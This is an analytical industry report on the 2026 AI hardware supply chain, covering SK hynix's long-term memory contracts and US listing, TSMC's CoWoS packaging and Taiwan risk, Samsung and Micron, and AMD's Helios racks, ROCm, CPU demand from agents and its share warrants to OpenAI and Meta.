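SK hynix and Samsung each plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants in South Korea, and Fortune (2026) warns of a glut if demand cools. An analyst in Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix’s record US IPO tests the AI trade’s hottest corner* expects SK hynix's first new factory in Yongin to increase the company's capacity by about 60% by 2030. SK hynix forecasts that demand for DRAM will grow by about 25% in 2027. Four years of growth at that rate would multiply demand by 2.4, so a 60% expansion would not cause a glut by itself, but it easily could if AI spending stalled.

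SK hynix argues that long-term contracts have changed the business. It has signed agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers pay deposits, and prices follow the market within an agreed range, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter…*, sees memory becoming a contracted business limited by supply and the old pattern of boom and bust giving way, at least for now.

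The company also says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes orders still under negotiation. Customers are asking for more than twice the HBM that SK hynix can supply, but in a shortage buyers often request more than they need, and from several suppliers at once. They may drop those requests once memory is easy to get.

The value of the signed contracts in a downturn depends on their minimum prices and deposits, and SK hynix has published neither. Suppose a customer has promised to pay at least $10 per unit and left a deposit of $1.50 per unit. If the market price falls to $7, the customer saves $3 per unit by buying elsewhere and loses only the deposit. It might still honor the contract to secure supply for the next shortage, or because a court could make it pay, but it would have a reason to renegotiate.

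Contracts already cap the price of about half of all DRAM purchases, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), which reports TrendForce's forecast for the last quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10–15%, more slowly than before, partly because of these caps and partly because PC and phone makers can hardly pay more.

SK hynix says it can also avoid a glut by adjusting its own expansion. It plans to construct the new factory buildings early but open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. That would help, but if SK hynix alone holds back, it may lose sales to Samsung, Micron or CXMT.

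So far SK hynix's forecasts for this boom have been too cautious. In October 2025 it expected HBM to remain scarce through 2027, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix* (2025), and it now expects a general memory shortage until 2030. The contracts will probably make the next downturn slower and milder, but they can't prevent one, because nearly half of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 has no signed buyer and the contract prices move with the market.

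### The Nasdaq listing

SK hynix's shares have also traded in New York since 10 July 2026. The company sold 177.9 million American depositary receipts (ADRs), certificates that let US investors hold a foreign company's shares, at $149 each. Ten ADRs represent one Seoul-listed share, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026). The sale raised $26.5 billion, which Gordon (2026) described as the largest US listing ever by a foreign company.

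SK hynix said it would spend all the money from its US listing on capacity. The Next Web's *SK Hynix sets a $29 billion US listing* (2026) lists the factory in Yongin, an advanced packaging plant in Cheongju and extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Edaily (2026) quoted SK group chairman Chey Tae-won as saying the listing would also let the company reach US and global shareholders as well as Korean ones.

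The second reason looks more important in hindsight. The sale brought in about 40 trillion won, but by October SK hynix had completed a share buyback of the same size and approved another for 20 trillion won. It also held 114.5 trillion won in cash (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). With that much cash, it could have paid for the factories without selling shares, although in July it could not be sure that memory prices would stay so high.

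The listing created 17.79 million new shares, about 2.5% of the previous total. Counting them raises the estimate of SK hynix's market value on 21 September to between $0.97 trillion and $0.99 trillion, before subtracting any shares the company had bought back by then. At that day's price in Seoul, the shares behind ten ADRs were worth about $1,354, or 9% less than investors had paid for the ADRs in July.

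## TSMC, Samsung and Micron

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators and the custom chips that Broadcom develops with its customers, so it makes the chip whether a buyer chooses an Nvidia GPU or a TPU. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that GPUs, CPUs and custom accelerators all need the same kind of advanced production lines. TSMC and its customers decide together how to divide the wafers, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

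TSMC was worth about $2.1 trillion on 8 October 2026, more than any other listed company in Asia (권, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아*). Its shares had risen more than 64% since the start of the year.

### How CoWoS joins the chips

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly:

1. A factory makes the interposer, the thin connecting layer. In the classic version this is a silicon wafer with dense wiring but no transistors, and with copper-filled holes that will carry signals and power to the underside.
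2. Machines place accelerator dies and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer. Thousands of tiny solder bumps connect them to the wiring.
3. TSMC fills the gaps with resin and grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper reaches the surface.
4. It cuts the wafer into separate modules, each with its own accelerator and memory.
5. It mounts each module on a substrate, a small board with more widely spaced contacts that fit an ordinary circuit board. Then it adds a lid to carry away heat and tests the result.

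Eight stacks of HBM4 have 16,384 data connections, and the contacts on a circuit board are much too far apart to fit that many. A mistake late in the process is expensive because a failed module can waste the accelerator dies and all eight memory stacks.

The machines that print chip patterns expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters, at a time. A larger interposer has to combine several fields. Some newer versions use small silicon bridges set in resin, because a large sheet of silicon is fragile. TSMC already mass-produces packages five fields in size and is developing versions of nine and 14, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report with a transcript of the October call.

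Larger packages use up packaging capacity quickly. A round wafer 300 millimeters across holds at most 12 square interposers of five fields each, but only three of 14 fields each. A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month could make up to 120,000 of the smaller packages or 30,000 of the larger ones. Each larger interposer has 2.8 times the area, but the line's total output by area would still be 30% lower because more of each wafer's edge is wasted. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels, to keep the cost of such packages down.

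### Why TSMC limits how many accelerators can be sold

In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had named high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the main shortage, and a shortage of either can delay sales.

Wei even welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, EMIB-T. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and an accelerator that Intel packages can still contain a TSMC die, so more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

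Wafers are scarce too. One analyst on the July call assumed that demand for TSMC's newest processes exceeded supply by 30–50%. Wei gave no number but called the gap very big. AI companies can outbid phone makers for existing lines, as they did in 2025, but they now also want CPUs for AI agents, and those CPUs are made on the same lines.

TSMC can't expand quickly. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high-volume production. In the meantime the company is converting older equipment and getting more wafers out of each factory.

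TSMC also has to judge how much of the demand is real. Each customer plans to win a large share of the market, and those plans can't all come true. Wei told analysts that he believed every customer, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC therefore sends teams to check whether the data centers in its customers' plans have buildings and electricity. These checks protect TSMC against chips sitting in storage, but they can't show whether the data centers will earn enough to justify the next round of orders.

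### TSMC's quarter to September 2026

TSMC's net profit rose 68.7% from a year earlier to NT$763 billion (about $24 billion), according to Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026), which draws on the company's release and management report. The other figures below come from TSMC's July and October calls.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Forecast, October–December 2026 |
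|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion | $52.3–54.3 billion |
| Gross margin | 67.7% | 66.4% | 65–67% |
| Operating margin | 60.3% | 58.7% | 56.5–58.5% |
| High-performance computing, share of revenue | 66% | 68% | – |
| Smartphones, share of revenue | 22% | 21% | – |
| Capital spending | $15.7 billion | $13.8 billion | – |

High-performance computing brought in about $32 billion, but the category also includes PC processors and network chips. TSMC said in January 2026 that AI accelerators made up less than 20% of its 2025 revenue. Their share has probably grown since, but the 68% figure still overstates how much TSMC depends on AI.

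The gross margin fell mainly because of the new 2-nanometer process, whose share of wafer revenue rose from 3% to 8% in one quarter. Names like "2-nanometer" refer to generations of technology, and newer ones have lower numbers. A new process costs more per good chip while the factory is still improving its yield and filling its lines.

TSMC could probably charge more. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, but said TSMC would not raise prices four- or fivefold because its customers could not survive that. Restraint is also in TSMC's interest, because much higher prices would give Nvidia and others a reason to pay for a second foundry, even one with lower yields.

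TSMC now expects revenue to grow 44% in dollar terms in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It plans to spend $60–64 billion on capital investment that year, about a third of its revenue. Of that spending, 70–80% is for advanced processes and 10–20% is for packaging, testing and related work. Analysts expect capital spending to average $75 billion across their forecasts for 2027, according to 张.

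TSMC's risk is in its factories. If chip orders fell, it would still bear the cost of buildings and machines it had ordered years earlier. Unlike Nvidia and Broadcom, it does not invest in its customers' customers or help finance them.

### The dependence on Taiwan

Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, which were together worth more than $8 trillion on 21 September, all rely on TSMC. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan. SK hynix orders the base dies for its HBM4 from TSMC, and Micron makes much of its own DRAM in Taiwan. Even Samsung, which has its own foundry, sells HBM for accelerators that TSMC packages. A long stoppage in Taiwan would therefore hurt all of these companies at once.

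An earthquake, a fuel shortage or a Chinese blockade could stop production at TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The island has frequent earthquakes, although TSMC restored most of its production within days of a strong one in April 2024. Taiwan also imports nearly all of its fuel. China claims the island and regularly holds military exercises around it, and a blockade could stop the factories without damaging them.

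If TSMC stopped production for a month, its customers would lose more revenue than TSMC would. TSMC's sales are about $16 billion a month, while Nvidia's alone are about $39 billion. The full effect on Nvidia's sales would come later, because finished accelerators ship weeks after their dies leave the foundry.

TSMC's main answer is to build abroad. It has committed $265 billion to Arizona, including $100 billion that it added in July for more chip factories and packaging plants. Its schedule for new 3-nanometer factories is:

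| Location | Start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC is also building a plant in Germany for car and industrial chips and has sent a team to assess sites in Texas. Wei said the company was in talks to use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk's companies plan to build, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant.

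These projects will reduce the dependence only slowly. In the next few years TSMC plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan. 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* gives a total of nearly 20, compared with the four or five TSMC usually builds at once. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* gives nearly 25, which may include projects other than new plants. The current growth in 2-nanometer production is at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, both in Taiwan.

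When TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The packaging plants planned for Arizona would make that trip unnecessary. TSMC has also ordered $2 billion of silicon interposers from the American foundry GlobalFoundries, according to a headline that 张 links to.

TSMC's foreign factories cost more to run, and the company expects them to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in later years. At the latest quarter's revenue, three to four points would be $1.4–1.9 billion per quarter. That is a small cost for protection against a stoppage, but the protection extends only to chips that TSMC can make and package outside Taiwan.

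If Taiwan's factories stopped, customers that hadn't prepared would need years to switch to Samsung or Intel. Engineers adapt a design to one foundry's process, and moving it requires a new layout, new test chips and new production lines. Wei estimated that the whole process takes about five years and said choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven". He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, and those that prepare early could move some products sooner.

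### Samsung

Samsung makes memory, runs a foundry and sells phones, televisions and home appliances. It also makes displays, including those in many of its competitors' phones. It competes with SK hynix and Micron in memory, and with TSMC and Intel in foundry work.

Samsung reported preliminary revenue of 195 trillion won (about $147 billion) and an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $81 billion) for July to September 2026, according to 권. That was the highest quarterly operating profit any technology company had reported. In November, Nvidia reported a slightly lower operating profit of about $77 billion for the quarter to October 2026.

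Samsung's revenue rose by about 109 trillion won from a year earlier, and its operating profit rose by about 95 trillion. It kept 87% of the additional revenue as profit, a sign that most of that revenue came from higher memory prices and not from selling more products. Samsung had about 38% of a global DRAM market worth almost $200 billion in the quarter, so it sold roughly $75 billion of DRAM, about half of its total revenue.

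Samsung's operating margin was 55%, compared with 80% at SK hynix, because Samsung also sells phones and appliances, which earn much less per dollar of sales than memory. Expensive memory also hurts Samsung's phone business. When the phone division buys memory from the chip division, a higher price only moves profit between them. Samsung as a whole gains only if it can charge more for the phone or sell the memory to another company.

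In HBM, Samsung began 2026 far behind SK hynix and may have been level with it or ahead by the autumn. Its 12-layer HBM3E had taken well over a year to pass Nvidia's tests. For HBM4, Samsung chose a newer DRAM process than its rivals and made the base die in its own foundry. This was risky because two new technologies had to work at once, but Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026 and rated each connection at 11.7 gigabits per second, above the 10.7 that Nvidia's Rubin GPU needs. SK hynix's delays with HBM4 then gave Samsung a chance to catch up.

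The foundry has been Samsung's weak point. Analysts estimate that it lost money in 2024 and 2025, when low yields drove away customers for its newest processes. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips through 2033, which gave Samsung a large customer for its new factory in Taylor, Texas. Samsung can use money from the memory boom to improve the foundry, but it can't buy customers' trust, which Wei counts among the fundamentals of the business, along with technology and manufacturing.

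Samsung's value rose because of the memory shortage and the company's recovery in HBM. The shortage contributed far more to profit in 2026. HBM may matter more if ordinary memory becomes cheap again, because few companies can make HBM and buyers negotiate its price further ahead.

### Micron

Micron, based in Boise, Idaho, is the only large American maker of DRAM, and it also makes NAND flash. Its profit closely follows memory prices because it has no phone business or foundry to offset a fall in them. In the fiscal year that ended in August 2023, during the last glut, it lost $5.8 billion on revenue of $15.5 billion.

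Two years later Micron earned $8.5 billion on revenue of $37.4 billion. In the quarter to November 2025, when the shortage had only begun, it earned $5.2 billion on revenue of $13.6 billion, with a gross margin of 56%. Samsung, SK hynix and the Chinese maker CXMT together took about three-quarters of the world's DRAM revenue in July to September 2026. If Micron got most of the rest, its DRAM sales that quarter were roughly $45 billion, more than three times its total revenue in the quarter to November 2025.

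Those prices, rather than Micron's position in HBM, explain most of the rise in its value, since its HBM market share slipped in the second quarter of 2026 as Samsung's grew. Micron entered the AI boom late. It skipped HBM3, the generation SK hynix made for Nvidia's H100, and went straight to HBM3E, which Nvidia used in the H200 in 2024. Micron plans to have TSMC make the base die for a later version, HBM4E.

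In December 2025, Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply more to large customers such as data center operators. The decision made sense during a shortage, but it left Micron more dependent on the few buyers its rivals also rely on.

Being an American company has both helped and hurt Micron. The US government awarded it more than $6 billion to build factories in Idaho and New York, part of the company's plan to invest about $200 billion in the United States. In 2023, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. The company also had an advantage with American investors, who could buy its shares on Nasdaq long before SK hynix listed there in July 2026.

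Micron still makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. The first of its new Idaho factories is due to begin producing wafers in 2027, and the New York site will take years longer. If the shortage lasts until 2030, as SK hynix expects, both could open while prices are high. If it ends sooner, Micron will be adding capacity as prices fall.

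## AMD and its two data center businesses

AMD sells two kinds of processor to AI data centers. Its Instinct accelerators are GPUs that compete with Nvidia's, and its EPYC processors are server CPUs that compete mainly with Intel's. AMD can sell EPYC processors even to customers that get their accelerators elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, chose EPYC for the servers that contain its first custom accelerator, which it developed with Broadcom, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

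### Processors made of several dies

AMD builds both kinds of processor from several small dies, called chiplets, joined in one package. Turin, the fifth generation of EPYC, has up to 16 dies with CPU cores around a central die that handles memory and outside connections. The MI355X accelerator has eight compute dies on top of two larger dies that carry data, with eight stacks of HBM beside them.

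Small dies waste less silicon. Suppose a wafer has an average of 0.1 flaws per square centimeter, scattered at random. The chance that a die has no flaw is e^(–0.1 × area), where e is about 2.718 and the area is in square centimeters:

| | One large die | Eight small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 8 cm² | 1 cm² |
| Chance that a die has no flaw | 45% | 90% |
| Silicon used per good processor | 17.8 cm² | 8.8 cm² |

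A flaw in the large die ruins all 8 cm², while a flaw in a small die ruins only 1 cm². In practice, small dies save less silicon than this, because manufacturers can often switch off the damaged part of a large die and sell the rest.

AMD can also make each die with the process that suits it. The circuits that do calculations benefit most from TSMC's newest and most expensive process, while the dies that carry data can use an older one. AMD can make many CPU models from a few die designs by varying the number of dies in each model.

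But signals between dies take more time and energy than signals within one, and the packaging line has more parts to join. Nvidia takes the same approach with fewer pieces, joining two large dies in each Rubin GPU.

### The Instinct accelerators

AMD launched the MI350 series in June 2025 and the MI400 series in 2026. In its filings, AMD usually calls the newer chips the MI450 series, and the model in its own rack is the MI455X. The table gives AMD's figures for the fastest model of each series.

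| | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM3E | 432 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB per second | 19.6 TB per second |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 10 petaflops | 40 petaflops |
| GPUs in one tightly linked group | 8 | 72 |
| Link speed per GPU, both directions | 1.1 TB per second | 3.6 TB per second |

The MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4, while Nvidia's Rubin has eight. Each of AMD's stacks needs to deliver only 1.63 TB per second, or about 6.4 gigabits per second on each of its 2,048 connections. That is below the HBM4 standard of 8 gigabits and far below the 10.7 that Rubin needs. AMD can therefore use memory too slow to pass Nvidia's tests, but it needs 50% more stacks per GPU at a time when HBM is scarce.

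The largest change is in the links between GPUs. A customer with MI355X servers can split a model across eight GPUs before the data has to pass through slower network cards. Nvidia began selling racks with 72 linked GPUs in 2024, which gave it a lead of about two years with the largest models.

### Helios compared with Nvidia's rack

Helios is AMD's first rack-scale system. AMD bought the server company ZT Systems for $4.4 billion in March 2025 to get engineers who could design one. It kept the design staff and sold the factories to the contract manufacturer Sanmina seven months later, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the quarter to June. Helios follows an open rack design from Meta, and Broadcom's Ethernet chips connect its GPUs.

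| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 MI455X | 72 Rubin |
| CPU cores | 4,608 in 18 CPUs | 3,168 in 36 CPUs |
| HBM | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Total HBM bandwidth | 1,400 TB per second | 1,600 TB per second |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers | 2,900 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops |
| Links within the rack, both directions | 260 TB per second | 260 TB per second |
| Links to other racks, both directions | 43 TB per second | 29 TB per second |

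Each company supplied the figures for its own rack, and AMD published most of its figures before the first Helios shipped. The peak speeds are hard to compare because Nvidia's 3,600 petaflops applies to inference and relies on hardware that compresses data during the calculation. Nvidia's training rating works out to 2,520 petaflops, less than AMD's 2,900. A Helios rack is also about twice as wide as a standard one.

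Helios has 50% more memory but 11% less bandwidth. Suppose both racks run a model that takes up 500 GB, each conversation takes up another 1 GB, and only the speed of the memory limits the answers:

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that fit in memory | 30,600 | 20,200 |
| Tokens per second for each, with memory full | 45 | 76 |
| Tokens per second in total | 1.39 million | 1.55 million |

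Helios can serve more users at once, but each waits longer and the total output is about 10% lower. The extra memory is more useful when many conversations are idle. While an AI agent waits for a program to finish, its data must stay in memory, but the GPU doesn't have to read that data until the agent continues.

Independent tests have mostly covered AMD's older chips. In October 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis began publishing regular inference tests called InferenceMAX. The MI355X did well against Nvidia's eight-GPU servers on some models, but Nvidia's 72-GPU rack was far ahead on a large mixture-of-experts model. Helios should reduce that gap, since it links as many GPUs as Nvidia's rack does.

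The evidence on Helios still comes mainly from AMD. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) relays AMD's statement that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are running workloads on the first racks. Su told analysts that performance was very strong. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cites Reuters in describing Meta as still testing its early systems. A successful test with a few racks can't show how often racks will fail or how well they will work together when thousands are running.

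### ROCm and the customers' doubts

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is a collection of compilers, libraries and tools for running calculations on AMD GPUs. Most of it is open source, so customers can read the code and fix it themselves. ROCm's programming language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA, and a conversion tool can translate much of a CUDA program automatically.

The translated program may still run slowly. Nvidia's GPUs process threads, the small parts of a calculation, in groups of 32, while AMD's accelerators up to the MI350 series use groups of 64. A routine that divides its work into 32 parts can leave half of each group idle on these AMD chips, so an engineer has to reorganize it by hand.

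AMD's reputation also makes customers hesitate. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis reported that bugs kept the MI300X, an earlier accelerator, well below its rated speed in training, and that getting good results took help from AMD's engineers. A small company could not count on such help. In October 2025, The Decoder's *AMD signs a long term deal to supply OpenAI with multiple generations* noted that software and networking problems had held AMD back for years.

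The software has improved since then. AMD released ROCm 10 in 2026 with new libraries and compilers. Blackwood lists the ease of moving software among the measures that matter for hyperscalers, along with network behavior, total cost and the capacity AMD actually delivers. The first Helios customers all have engineers who can adapt their software, so their orders are weak evidence that ROCm is ready for everyone else. But companies of this size buy most accelerators, and their fixes to ROCm can help smaller users later.

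AMD is also looking beyond GPUs. It has agreed to buy Taalas, which designs specialized inference chips, and World Labs, which develops AI models that represent three-dimensional space. Su expects both deals to close by the end of 2026.

### Why AI agents need CPUs

A chatbot's answer needs little CPU work. The CPU receives the question, passes it to the GPUs and sends back the text. An agent that repairs a program needs much more. The model requests a file, and a CPU finds and opens it. The model then writes a correction, and a CPU compiles the program and runs its tests. If a test fails, the model processes the error message and writes another correction. Web searches, database queries and calls to other software also run mostly on CPUs.

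Faster accelerators can increase the need for CPUs. Suppose a group of GPUs can generate text for 600 agents at once, and each step takes 4 seconds of text generation followed by 6 seconds of work on one CPU core. For every agent generating text, 1.5 others are using a CPU, so the system needs 900 cores. If new GPUs generate text twice as fast, that part of each step takes 2 seconds, but the CPU work still takes 6. Now 1,800 agents are using CPUs while 600 generate text, so the operator needs twice as many cores to keep the same number of GPUs busy.

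Real agents vary widely in how many cores they need. An agent waiting for a website hardly uses its core, so several can share one, while an agent compiling a large program may use dozens.

AMD also sells CPUs for this work in racks that contain no accelerators. Its Helion design, which server makers planned to start shipping at the end of 2026, holds up to 144 CPUs of the new Venice generation. Together they have 36,864 cores, enough for that many agents using one core each. AMD began selling Venice in the quarter to September. Its partners have committed to more than 240 server designs, 20% more than for Turin, according to Kovar.

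In May 2026 Su predicted that the CPU market would grow by 35% a year for five years, as Jain (2026), in *AMD Soars Past $750B Market Cap For First Time*, reported. It had previously grown by 3–4% a year, and as recently as 2025 AMD had expected 18–20%. The difference adds up quickly:

| Growth per year | Size of the market after five years |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1.2 times as large |
| 19% | 2.4 times as large |
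| 35% | 4.5 times as large |

Su also expected the market to exceed $120 billion by 2030. It would reach that size by growing 35% a year from about $27 billion in 2025. Those numbers fit server CPUs but not the whole CPU market, since PC processors alone bring in more than $27 billion a year.

The forecast comes from a company that sells CPUs, but demand already exceeded what the industry could make. Su said supply was tight because nobody had foreseen the surge in demand, and that the industry was resolving the bottlenecks quickly. AMD's two businesses also compete with each other for scarce production capacity. AMD described Venice in 2025 as a 2-nanometer processor, and the MI455X's compute dies use the same generation of TSMC's technology.

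AMD could lose market share even as the market grows. Intel also sells server CPUs, Nvidia sells its Vera CPU separately, and Amazon and Google design CPUs for their own data centers.

### OpenAI's and Meta's rights to AMD shares

AMD attracted two of its largest accelerator customers partly by offering them warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. OpenAI received one in October 2025, and Meta received a similar one in February 2026. The terms come from AMD's June quarterly report, its *Form 8-K* (2025) announcing the OpenAI agreement, and the text of the Meta filing on Boardroom Alpha.

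| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Planned purchases | 6 gigawatts of GPUs | 6 gigawatts of GPUs |
| Binding commitment | First gigawatt | First gigawatt |
| Shares under the warrant | Up to 160 million | Up to 160 million |
| Price per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Highest share-price target | $600 | $600 |
| Expiry | 5 October 2030 | 23 February 2031 |

OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for all its AMD shares. At AMD's closing price of $615.52 on 21 September 2026, they would have been worth $98.5 billion.

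The customers earn the shares in portions. The first depends on delivery of the first gigawatt, and the last on purchases of all 6 gigawatts. Each portion also has a target for AMD's share price, which rises to $600 for the last one. OpenAI's warrant has additional conditions on how the shares perform. After earning a portion, a customer must still meet technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the shares.

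AMD's shares were above $600 when the company passed $1 trillion in September. That alone did not release the last portion, because neither customer had bought close to 6 gigawatts. AMD blacked out the detailed schedule in the public copy of OpenAI's warrant, so outsiders can't tell how long the price must stay above $600. A price listing on FinancialContent's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026) showed the shares at $483.90 around the time of AMD's results on 3 November.

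Neither company had earned any shares by 27 June, according to the quarterly report. They can't have earned the first portion by the end of September either. Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, said on the call announcing the Meta deal that each gigawatt should bring in "significant double digit billions" of dollars (AMD, 2026). AMD's entire data center revenue for July to September was $8.5 billion, so it had not yet delivered a full gigawatt of the new GPUs.

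If both customers receive all their shares, AMD will have about 1.95 billion shares instead of 1.63 billion. OpenAI and Meta will then own 16% of the company, or about a sixth, which matches the calculation in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026). If AMD's total value stayed the same, every existing share would lose 16% of its value.

The warrants work like a discount that grows with the share price. The OpenAI filing even requires both sides to treat the warrant as a sales discount for US income tax. Each gigawatt earns a customer 26.7 million shares on average:

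| AMD's share price | Value of the shares per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| $165, when AMD signed with OpenAI | $4.4 billion |
| $484, early November 2026 | $12.9 billion |
| $600 | $16.0 billion |

The actual amounts will differ if the portions are unequal. If a gigawatt of GPUs sells for $20 billion, a customer that received $16 billion in AMD shares would get back 80% of the price. AMD would still receive the cash, and its other shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company.

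In AMD's defense, its existing shareholders gain first. AMD was worth $267 billion when it announced the OpenAI deal, according to RTÉ. At $600 a share, existing shares would be worth about $980 billion and the customers' shares $192 billion. The two customers also have a reason to improve ROCm, because they benefit from a higher AMD share price.

Critics can respond that much of the rise came from demand for CPUs, which did not depend on the warrants. The deals also make it harder to judge how competitive AMD's accelerators are, because a customer that receives valuable shares for buying AMD's GPUs may choose them even if Nvidia's are somewhat better.

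AMD supports some partners in other ways. By June it had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of their data center leases, and it later promised to invest up to $5 billion through 2028. These amounts are small compared with Broadcom's guarantees of up to $72 billion for Anthropic's leases.

### The quarter to September 2026

AMD reported revenue of $13.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier. Analysts had expected $13.1 billion, according to 박. The latest figures in the table come from Blackwood and from 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), which both summarize AMD's release. Most of the 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates.

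| | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | $4.3 billion | $6.7 billion | $8.5 billion |
| PC processors | $2.8 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Gaming | $1.3 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Embedded chips | $0.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Total revenue | $9.2 billion | $11.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Gross margin | 52% | 54% | 54% |
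| Net income | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.4 billion |

Embedded chips go into products such as industrial machines and network equipment. The data center business provided 64% of AMD's revenue and more than all of its growth, since sales of its other products fell slightly. Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter to October was almost 13 times AMD's.

AMD doesn't publish how its data center revenue divides between CPUs and accelerators, but Su said that sales of server CPUs to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled in the quarter in which AMD passed $1 trillion. Data center revenue as a whole rose 97%, so sales of accelerators and other data center products must have grown by less than that, even though AMD's accelerators attract more attention than its CPUs.

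The data center business had an operating profit of $2.9 billion, or 34% of its revenue, before stock-based pay and the costs of past acquisitions. Nvidia's operating margin is about twice as high. AMD has to spread the cost of designing GPUs, CPUs and racks over much smaller sales, and its gross margin is about 20 percentage points lower.

Net income grew by only 6% from the previous quarter, although operating profit grew by 42%. One reason was a $1.1 billion charge for a change in the value of the customers' warrants. Colliander explains that the charge cost AMD no cash and appeared because deliveries under the agreements had begun. More charges are likely as AMD ships more GPUs, and they can grow if AMD's share price rises. AMD's adjusted profit of $3.5 billion excludes the charge, which makes quarters easier to compare but leaves out a cost of winning the orders.

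### Firm orders, plans and forecasts

AMD expects revenue of $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the last quarter of 2026, as production of Helios and Venice increases. Analysts had expected $16.2 billion. Su's forecasts for 2027 exceed customers' firm orders by much more than this forecast does.

| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data center revenue, July–September 2026 | $8.5 billion | Recorded |
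| First gigawatt each for OpenAI and Meta | 2 gigawatts | Binding commitments, deliveries under way |
| Further purchases by OpenAI and Meta | 10 gigawatts | Plan |
| AMD accelerators that customers expect to install in 2027 | About 3 gigawatts | Plan |
| Total revenue in 2027 | More than 80% above 2026 | Forecast |

In August Su said that AMD's data center sales should double in 2027. The November forecast implies slightly more. If fourth-quarter revenue is $17 billion, total revenue for 2026 would be about $52 billion, up from $34.6 billion in 2025. An 80% increase would bring it to $94 billion in 2027. Su expects about 80% of that, or $75 billion, to come from data centers. If AMD's other businesses stay level at the end of 2026, data center revenue for the year will be about $33 billion and would have to grow about 2.3-fold to reach $75 billion.

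Investors can't confirm that forecast from AMD's accounts. At the end of June, its contracts of more than a year included only $222 million of future revenue, compared with $164.6 billion at Broadcom in early May. AMD's figure is a poor measure of demand because it excludes shorter contracts and evidently leaves out the gigawatts that OpenAI and Meta have committed to buy. Investors therefore have to rely mainly on what AMD and its customers say about their plans.

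AMD had also secured little of its supply for 2027 by then. Revenue of $94 billion at a gross margin of 55% would mean production costs of about $42 billion. In June AMD had firm purchase commitments of $30.3 billion, but only $5.5 billion of that was for 2027, and it included some rented cloud computing. AMD would lose less than Nvidia and Broadcom if customers postponed their orders, but it had less assurance of getting enough wafers, packaging and memory.

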